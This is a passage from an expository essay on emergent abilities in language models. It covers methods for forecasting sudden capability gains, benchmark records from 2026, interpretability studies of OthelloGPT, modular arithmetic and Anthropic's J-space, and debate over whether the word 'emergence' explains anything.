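| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the second method was off by only 0.05% of the actual value. On Emoji Movie, the same method was off by 19%, and the simpler method did better. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit, which corresponds to about 2.6 times the computation. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, but a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts is still on the part of the curve before the steep rise. The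 experiment shows that small models improve steadily on that part, but it doesn't test the steep rise itself.

Hu and colleagues described the curves for eight further tasks, which involved picking up unusual patterns from examples, but did not forecast them. In five, the success rate accelerated more than the formula allows. The other three were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. They proved that having several steps in a task cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task. They suggest that a network may contain two methods of solving a task, one of which improves faster and eventually takes over. A curve that assumes two methods fitted the data better, though more adjustable constants make any curve easier to fit. If they are right, a forecaster who sees only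 the slower method at work will underestimate how well larger models perform.

### Predicting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. The scores were so closely related that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first number alone captured nearly 80% and is roughly an average of all the scores. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

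The method then has two parts:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

accuracy on a new task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S stands for a model's three numbers, and C for its training computation. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation, but every family shares the constants β and α. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A steep rise therefore doesn't prevent prediction, provided that the available models show where on the curve it begins.

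For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curve only to models trained with at most a quarter of that computation, because too many of the others already solved the problems almost perfectly. They report accurate predictions on all four tasks, and far larger errors when they predicted from computation alone. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves still worked, so Ruan and colleagues had not merely adjusted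 them to fit known results.

However, the tests used values of S measured on the strong models themselves. They show that a model's ordinary benchmark scores can be used to predict how well it will unscramble words, but those scores exist only after the model has been trained. Because the method used benchmark scores, it could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that acts over many steps, although OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training computation. Forecasting a model that does not exist yet requires extrapolating S from smaller models in its family and then predicting the ability from S, so the errors of both steps combine. If the developer changes the training method, the family's constants may no longer apply.

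### Locating a jump while every model is at chance

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case the other methods can't handle, in which every available model scores no better than guessing. It uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that only saw examples in the prompt, so the jump appeared in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

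They described the score on a task as flat until the model's loss L falls to a threshold E, and as a rising straight line after that:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

B is the score before the jump, A is the slope after it, and D is the number of examples used for fine-tuning. The constants k, α and C determine how the threshold moves. Snell and colleagues made a forecast using OpenLLaMA, a public series of models whose developers had released copies from different points in training. They fine-tuned copies of the 3-billion-parameter version on different amounts of data and fitted the formulas to the results. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

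They compared the forecasts with the OpenLLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tasks. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They also left out the later copies to measure how early the method worked. On MMLU, it succeeded with models that had used 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass the threshold. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on the question set CommonsenseQA.

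A tolerance of 0.1 nats can allow a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They placed the threshold about 0.15 nats below that model's loss and calculated that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. On that estimate, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted size by more than a factor of two. Nobody has tested the APPS forecast, because testing it would require a larger model trained on the same data.

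Snell and colleagues also knew beforehand that a jump occurs on all four tasks they tested. Their results show that the method can locate a jump, but not that it can distinguish tasks where a jump is coming from tasks where models will stay at chance. The method also needs training examples for the task, so developers can use it to watch for an ability they already fear, but not to detect one that nobody has thought of. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts from partly solved problems have the same limitation.

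### Why single abilities resist prediction

Multiple-choice questions look like an easy target, since the loss on the right answer usually improves steadily. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced what happens between that loss and the final mark. The tester converts the loss into a probability for the right option, divides it by the total probability of all the options offered, and gives a mark if the right option has the largest share. The last two steps bring in the wrong options. Here is an invented example with two options:

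| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the wrong option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Large | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles each time, so it is easy to forecast. The score falls and then rises again because of the wrong option.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option correlated above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right option's probability by the total probability of the offered options, the share fell to 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the correlation. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump from a graph without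 making the score easier to predict.

In principle, a forecaster could extrapolate the probability of every wrong option too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise along with that of the right option, which is encouraging. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Nobody had yet shown that such forecasts work.

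In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, looking for a simple relationship between models' scores and how well they predicted ordinary text. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed such a relationship. The other 28 showed five patterns that can make extrapolation fail: scores fell as models got better at predicting text, changed direction, varied too erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

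The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, seemed to learn the reading test CoQA more slowly than models trained on another collection, RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on program code instead of web pages, the order reversed. They also compared results on ten tasks with those from a second study, which had tested its own models. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer options.

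The 39% figure describes how well a curve fits existing results, not how often forecasts succeed, and another set of tasks could give a very different number. Some irregular tasks might also look regular over a wider range of models. On the reading test BoolQ, for example, the second study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, whereas Gadre's models covered a wider range and showed one. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Still, they used well-known tasks and training datasets, so a developer takes a considerable risk by assuming that a chosen benchmark will follow a smooth curve.

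Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they averaged over dozens of tasks. The average can be predictable even if most of the tasks are not. Suppose that forecasts for 46 tasks are each wrong by about 10 percentage points, in unrelated directions. The forecast of the average will then typically be wrong by 10/√46, or about 1.5 points. If a new training method improves performance on all the tasks at once, the forecasts will err in the same direction and their errors will no longer cancel.

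*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that learns to extrapolate, still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments but frequently departs from it under realistic conditions. Models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly in ability because of what developers do after the first stage of training. The study therefore estimates the highest score that models reach with a given amount of computation. That may be the more useful number for someone who wants to know what skilled developers could get a model to do.

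### Forecasts during training

Chance also limits prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that otherwise identical networks can end up with different abilities when their random seeds differ. A forecaster who knows only a network's size and training data can at best give the probability that a training run will produce a given ability.

More information becomes available once training has started. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Induction relies on a component that looks back at the previous token, and this component forms first. The 30 models formed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction,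 with a rank correlation of 0.977. This typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the whole run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe also looked for false alarms. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten runs in which he had made induction impossible. A stricter rule that combined several signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The result comes from a single-author preprint on small models, and the method works only if researchers already know which component precedes an ability. Still, the result shows that the timing of an abrupt gain can vary by chance from run to run and yet be predictable within each run.

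### The record of 2026

Published scores show the same contrast between averages and single abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In a data insight of September 2026, it reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rise was somewhat uneven over shorter periods, with the record increasing by 6.0 points in the first three months and by 4.4 in the next four. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the rate was only 6 points a year, so a forecast based on those alone would have predicted less than half the progress.

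The record on ARC-AGI-3 changed far more abruptly. In this benchmark, a system has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the record was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

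The rise from 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks like the graphs of Wei and colleagues, but the horizontal axis shows time instead of model scale. Their definition also works only within one family of models, and here the developer, the data and the training method all changed. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and major investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The two scores don't show how much of the gain came from size.

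A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the games and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled, with no change in its number of parameters, when the company retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation.

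The standard harness tests both models under the same conditions, and on it GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. The gain is large, but the two models differ in more than size, even though both come from OpenAI. To show that the ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, OpenAI would have to train smaller versions of GPT-6 Astra in the same way, test them with the same harness and find that they score close to zero.

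## Emergence as a simpler description of what happens inside the network

Benchmark scores measure only a network's outputs, and Krakauer and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot establish emergence, however suddenly they improve. The researchers would use the word only when a network succeeds at a task because it has formed new coarse-grained variables, which are a few internal quantities that summarise many detailed ones. Someone who knows these variables should be able to explain or predict what the network does without examining its individual parameters.

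On this view, emergence doesn't require a jump in scores. Engineers can describe a fluid by its mass and pressure instead of tracking every molecule, and nothing abrupt has to happen for this to work. A jump isn't sufficient for emergence either. Some programs work only when they are complete, so adding the last missing loop can make a program that failed every test pass them all, but Krakauer and colleagues see no emergence in that. They likewise take Anderson's "more is different" to mean that a scientist needs different variables and rules at a higher level.

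### What counts as a simpler description

A set of rules stated in coarse-grained variables is an effective theory if it predicts behaviour without the details beneath. Carroll and Parola give this idea an exact form. Let a be the detailed state of a system, E_micro the rule that moves it forward by one step, and Φ the procedure that turns a detailed state into a summary. The summary has an effective theory if there is a simpler rule, E_macro, for which

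Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

Running the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then applying the simpler rule. Carroll and Parola allow this match to be approximate and to hold only under certain conditions.

Most summaries fail this test. In the four-state system that illustrated causal emergence, A, B and C lead at random to A, B or C, while D always leads to itself. A summary that records only whether the system is in D passes, because the present record determines the next one. But a summary that groups A with D and B with C fails, because the system always stays in the first group from D but leaves it two times out of three from A. Someone who knows only the group therefore lacks information that affects the prediction. Carroll and Parola note that throwing away details generally makes accurate prediction impossible, which is why we learn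 something about a system when we find a summary that still predicts accurately.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

| Condition | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Enough molecules together behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation | Iron becomes magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature |
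| Compression | The system uses a compressed representation to work more accurately or efficiently | A network that sees only moves in a game keeps track of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine | A few pure tones describe a chord that would otherwise take thousands of readings of air pressure |
| Generalization | What the system acquired for one task helps with different ones | The brain also uses its maps of physical space for information that isn't spatial |

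Krakauer and colleagues apply the list to "double descent", in which the error of some networks on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the networks grow. They reject other researchers' claim that this curve is a case of emergence, because simple statistical methods such as linear regression can produce the same curve. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, in which the curve has the same shape but there is also evidence from inside the network. In networks of a type common in image recognition, the peak of the curve coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights, which suggests that the networks had reorganised themselves.

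The list doesn't specify how many conditions a case must meet or how much shorter a description must be to count as compressed. The most important condition is that a coarse-grained description must still predict the system's behavior.

### Training and programming

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of complex system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complex order. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, not because of design or selection. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, absorb facts and rules from complicated surroundings, and adaptation adjusts their parts one by one. Complex behaviour is less remarkable in these systems because much of the complexity may have come from outside.

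They accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, but ask for evidence of both the global property and the local mechanisms that produce it. If extensive training has "programmed" the global property, they argue, people would hardly call it emergent. They worry that language may already contain a fairly complete description of the world. In the extreme case, a network would acquire an internal counterpart for every detail of its data and would neither need nor form a coarse-grained model.

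Their own examples make the remark about programming hard to apply. They count flocking as knowledge-in emergence, with evolution as the source of the rules that each bird follows, so a long process of adaptation doesn't exclude emergence. Training directly shapes a language model's output, but evolution would also have selected for the behaviour of the flock, not just of individual birds, if birds survived more often because their flocks avoided danger. The work they cite for flocking is a simulation whose rules Reynolds wrote by hand.

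Chalmers faced a similar problem in his 1990 note. He thought it odd to call the computations of a program in COBOL, a business programming language, emergent. The underlying circuits are simple, but the programmer has arranged them in a complicated way, so "you only get out what you put in". In a connectionist network, both the units and their arrangement seemed simple to him, and the interesting behaviour felt like getting something for nothing.

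Chalmers drew two definitions from this contrast. In the narrower one, emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. In the broader one, it occurs when a system has interesting properties that were not among its designer's goals. The broader definition also covers some conventional software. In an example Chalmers borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, an operating system becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although no programmer wrote that number into it.

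Under the narrower definition, whether a language model's abilities are emergent depends on the starting point. Developers specify a fairly simple design, which repeats the same kind of layer many times, and a simple training rule. An ability to add looks like something for nothing relative to these, if one ignores the enormous and varied training text. Relative to the finished network, with its billions of individually adjusted parameters, it looks more like the output of a COBOL program.

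The broader definition has a similar weakness, because whether an ability counts as emergent depends on how one describes the goal. Addition was not a goal of GPT-3's training if the goal was to predict the next token, but it was if the goal was to continue arithmetic problems correctly. Chalmers noticed the same ambiguity in evolution. Intelligence is emergent if one treats evolution as a process for copying genes, but not if one treats it as a process for designing intelligent organisms. He could accept both answers because he regarded emergence as psychological, but Krakauer and colleagues can't because they want it to be a property of the system.

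A programmer writes down the method, whereas training adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve and leaves the method open. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same arithmetic task. Training can therefore determine what a network does without determining how it does it. The proposal of Krakauer and colleagues concerns how the network does it, so extensive training is not by itself a reason to deny emergence. After millions of repetitions of a task, a network might end up with a compact method that nobody gave it.

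### A game board that the network never saw

The best-known candidate for such a method comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a GPT-type network trained on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and each move was represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens.

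The trained network, OthelloGPT, chose an illegal next move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy chose illegal moves in only 0.02% of cases.

Othello has an exact effective theory. Many different orders of play lead to the same position, and a player needs only that position and whose turn it is to work out which moves are legal. The question is whether the network also uses a representation of the board in place of the list of moves.

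Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from these activations, such as the colour of the disc on a certain square. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. A slightly more complex kind of probe was wrong about only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with roughly 26% in an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why the linear probes failed. They had been trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, but the network recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to predict whose disc it was could read the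 board.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then let the network finish its calculation. The edits could steer its predictions towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports almost perfect control with simple edits along directions found by linear probes.

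Krakauer and colleagues treat OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence through compression but call the causal evidence weak. That seems too harsh, because these interventions show that the representation affects the network's moves, even if they don't prove that the network relies on nothing else. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the search to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The models' board features were very similar, so the original result is less likely to be a peculiarity of one network. This is further evidence that networks represent the board, but it doesn't show how they use that representation.

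A more serious objection, which Krakauer and colleagues also mention, is that the network may use a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model. Researchers examining its circuits found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule marks three neighbouring squares as the opponent's when a player moves at the end of their row and the two nearest squares are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. Other components respond to particular arrangements of discs that make one move legal. When the researchers switched off single such components in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell slightly, so there is also causal evidence for these rules. The researchers could not rule out that a single compact algorithm exists alongside them.

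Describing OthelloGPT as tracking a board is compatible with describing it as using many heuristics. A conventional program that checked every square in parallel would also look like a mass of local checks to someone who saw only its circuits. The board may be a compact summary even though the network updates it with many separate rules. Someone who knows the board can predict nearly all of the network's moves, but probably needs the individual rules to predict its rare mistakes. By Carroll and Parola's standard, the board description would be an approximate effective theory.

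Heuristics also don't account for everything that game-playing networks do. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero's network represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its final choice depends crucially on these representations.

### Addition on a circle

Small networks that learn modular addition provide a cleaner example. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Networks trained on it can show "grokking", in which they first memorise the training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to solve problems they have not seen.

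Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that such networks learn. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. In general, for p numbers, the network in effect gives each possible answer c the score

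score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the numbers to add and the sum runs over a few frequencies k. The right answer has the highest score because every cosine is then 1. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. If p is 113 and k is 1, for example, an answer that is off by one still has a cosine of 0.998. At a frequency of 30, the same wrong answer has a cosine of about −0.10, so adding frequencies makes the right answer stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that the networks used between three and eight frequencies.

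This mechanism meets two of the five conditions well. The network replaces a complete table of sums for 113 numbers, which has 12,769 entries, with one rule (compression), and it expresses that rule in waves rather than separate numbers (a novel basis). Nanda and colleagues also tested the mechanism causally by removing parts of the calculation according to their frequency, and the effects confirmed that the network relied on the waves they had identified.

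The jump in performance hides a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation, the formation of the circuit that does the addition, and the removal of the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that performance improves suddenly in the last phase, when the memorised answers no longer drown out the general method. A researcher who looked only at performance on new problems would date the ability to the jump, although most of the mechanism formed earlier.

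Modular multiplication seemed at first to have no such compact method. When researchers broke the networks' calculations down into the waves that suit addition, they needed all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. If one uses the version of the analysis that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition by means of logarithms. With numbers from 1 to 6 and a clock of seven, for instance, every number is a power of 3:

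| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power, which is 5. This matches the direct calculation, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When researchers find no simple description of what happens inside a network, they may have been describing it in the wrong terms, just as the first linear probes of OthelloGPT classified pieces by colour rather than by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

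These networks are tiny and have a single task, which mathematicians already knew how to describe compactly. The networks show that training can produce a compact method, but not that it usually does in a network that has to predict every kind of text.

### Induction and grammar

Induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, is closer to what language models do. It is carried out by attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head records which token came before each position, and an "induction head" uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This description is short and applies to any pair of tokens, so it meets the conditions of compression and generalization.

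Howe found that the first of these heads forms before induction appears, but this finding is correlational. His test with an artificial language changed the training data rather than the heads, so it doesn't show how much a trained model's ability depends on them either.

Krakauer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of grammar learning by Angelica Chen and others as a candidate for emergence through scaling. During training, the loss fell abruptly as a new internal structure for syntax appeared, and this structure seemed to allow a simpler description of the network. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a flock, in which enough individuals produce a new collective pattern. The timing makes the structure a plausible cause of the improvement, but is not enough on its own to establish this.

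### A small workspace in a large model

Researchers have found both disorder and compact structure in commercial language models. Krakauer and colleagues quote 2025 work in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models reached its answers. The Anthropic researchers found "massive complexity" even in simple contexts, and concluded that only an enormous causal graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. If the whole model is like this, there are few effective theories of it to find.

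Anthropic's later research gives a more mixed picture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave one direction in activation space per token. The "J-space" is their name for the set of states that a small number of these directions can describe together. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

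Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model reasons with these concepts by giving it questions with an unstated middle step. For example, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

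They then compared the J-space with the rest of the activations on 90 questions of this kind. For each middle step, they built a representation by a separate method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Exchanging each part for that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in these shares of trials:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answer changed to match |
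|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the outside part's influence passed through the J-space. This is a strong causal test because it compares a small set of variables with everything outside that set.

The J-space doesn't control everything the model does. Given a Spanish passage, the model could name the language, a famous author who wrote in it and its word for "hello". When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, those answers changed to match French, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When they suppressed the most active directions across many layers, accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

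Anthropic published outside reactions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that this division between a shared workspace and automatic processing was neither part of the original design nor an explicit training target. They think it appeared because it is useful. This is a reason not to describe the mechanism as programmed, even if training programmed the behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some such space, but not that every detail of Anthropic's account is right.

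The J-space provides coarse-grained variables, but not yet an effective theory. Gurnee and colleagues have no rule that predicts its next state from its present one, and they cannot say in advance whether the model will use it for an arbitrary task. Their method also misses concepts that have no single-token name. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. Researchers can predict the effects of certain changes, but they must still run the full network to find out most of what happens next.

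### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a language model can have emergent capabilities without having emergent intelligence, which they define as the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot draw analogies between them or adapt one to a new purpose. People who understand the inverse-square law can apply that single idea to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues describe this as "less is more" and suspect that language models are closer to a vast collection of calculators.

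Krakauer and colleagues also cite a study in which monkeys and humans developed a particular pattern of brain activity as they learned associations between symbols by trial and error. Humans who received a verbal explanation developed the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated anything like this in a language model.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the J-space experiments, although Gurnee and colleagues did not present them as a reply. They took prompts that asked for France's capital, language or continent, and made the same exchange of "France" for "China" in each. The model then gave the Chinese capital, language and continent. A collection of separate calculators, each representing France in its own way, should not respond like this. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange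 produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the model does share concepts across questions, but unevenly.

Instructions also change what enters the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no line length appeared in the J-space. When the prompt asked for the length, the number appeared there, and replacing it with another number changed the answer. The question had made the information available for a new use without further training. This resembles the human case but is a weaker result, because the model used something it could already compute rather than learning a new structure.

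These results undermine the comparison with a collection of calculators. They don't show that language models find deep analogies between distant subjects, as a physicist does with the inverse-square law, and they don't address efficiency. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "intelligence" for solving problems quickly and with minimal energy, and they consider language models extremely inefficient. A model that could solve any problem a mathematician can would still not meet their definition if it used a thousand times as much energy.

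## Whether the word clarifies or obscures claims about sudden gains

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, objected to people who offer the noun "emergence" as the whole explanation. He argued that a person who hears that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions about how minds behave but no longer feels curious. He accepted the verb, and thought that saying chemistry "emerges" from the interactions of atoms does explain something if the speaker has a specific theory of those interactions.

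Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to see whether any meaning is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which he thought was just as informative. He also complained that the word applies to everything larger than a quark, since all of it arises from the interaction of smaller things. *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025) describes a reader offering him superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were examples too.

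His test works equally well on language models, where we can ask what someone learns from "addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3" that they would not learn from "GPT-3 can add."

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Several readers replied at the time that they had never taken "emergence" as an explanation, only as a description of systems that need one. Others thought the word ruled out many claims. For example, calling a bee colony's behaviour emergent denies that the queen controls it, as people once believed. One reader rejected the remark about non-superconductivity because a piece of metal that does not superconduct is made of smaller pieces that do not either, so the whole has no new property.

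The blogger DragonGod (2017), in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, made a similar point about mass. Elementary particles already have mass, so the mass of a brain is not emergent. But if consciousness is emergent, single neurons are not conscious to any degree, a prediction that could turn out false. DragonGod compared "emergent" to "recursive", a word for algorithms that solve a problem by applying themselves to smaller versions of it. Knowing that quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists, is recursive does not tell a programmer how to write it, but it narrows the possibilities.

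The comparison holds if "emergent" excludes as much as "recursive" does, but one commenter doubted that it does. Having mass may not be emergent, but weighing more than a kilogram is, because no atom in the brain weighs that much. The same goes for a computer's ability to run Microsoft Windows. Another commenter tried to exclude such trivial cases by calling a property emergent only if it makes no sense to ask about it for a single part. That definition would exclude consciousness, because people can sensibly ask whether a neuron is conscious, even if the answer is no. It would include size, because physicists have no single agreed measure of an electron's size.

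Yudkowsky had given a more general answer in 2009, after the programmer Eric S. Raymond defended the word "emergence". Raymond took it to mean that intelligence could not be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who defended the word gave it a different useful meaning. He wanted people to state what they meant instead of using the word.

A comment from the discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?* accuses Yudkowsky of attacking confused versions of the idea and ignoring its leading proponents. This is a fair criticism of his essay, since Bedau had published a definition ten years earlier that excludes many cases, but it does not address the complaint about people who use the word without defining it.

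### What the stricter definitions exclude

Bedau's weak emergence excludes savings accounts and every other system whose behavior can be worked out without running it step by step. Someone who calls a system weakly emergent predicts that nobody will find such a shortcut, and a single short derivation would refute them. Wei and colleagues exclude abilities that improve steadily, such as GPT-3's knowledge of trivia. Calling an ability emergent in their sense implies that smaller models of the same family will fail the same test. Krakauer and colleagues exclude a program that begins to work when somebody adds the last missing loop. Researchers can check a claim of emergence in their sense by changing a few of a network's internal variables and seeing whether its answers change as expected. Chalmers's strong emergence excludes everything that a computer program does.

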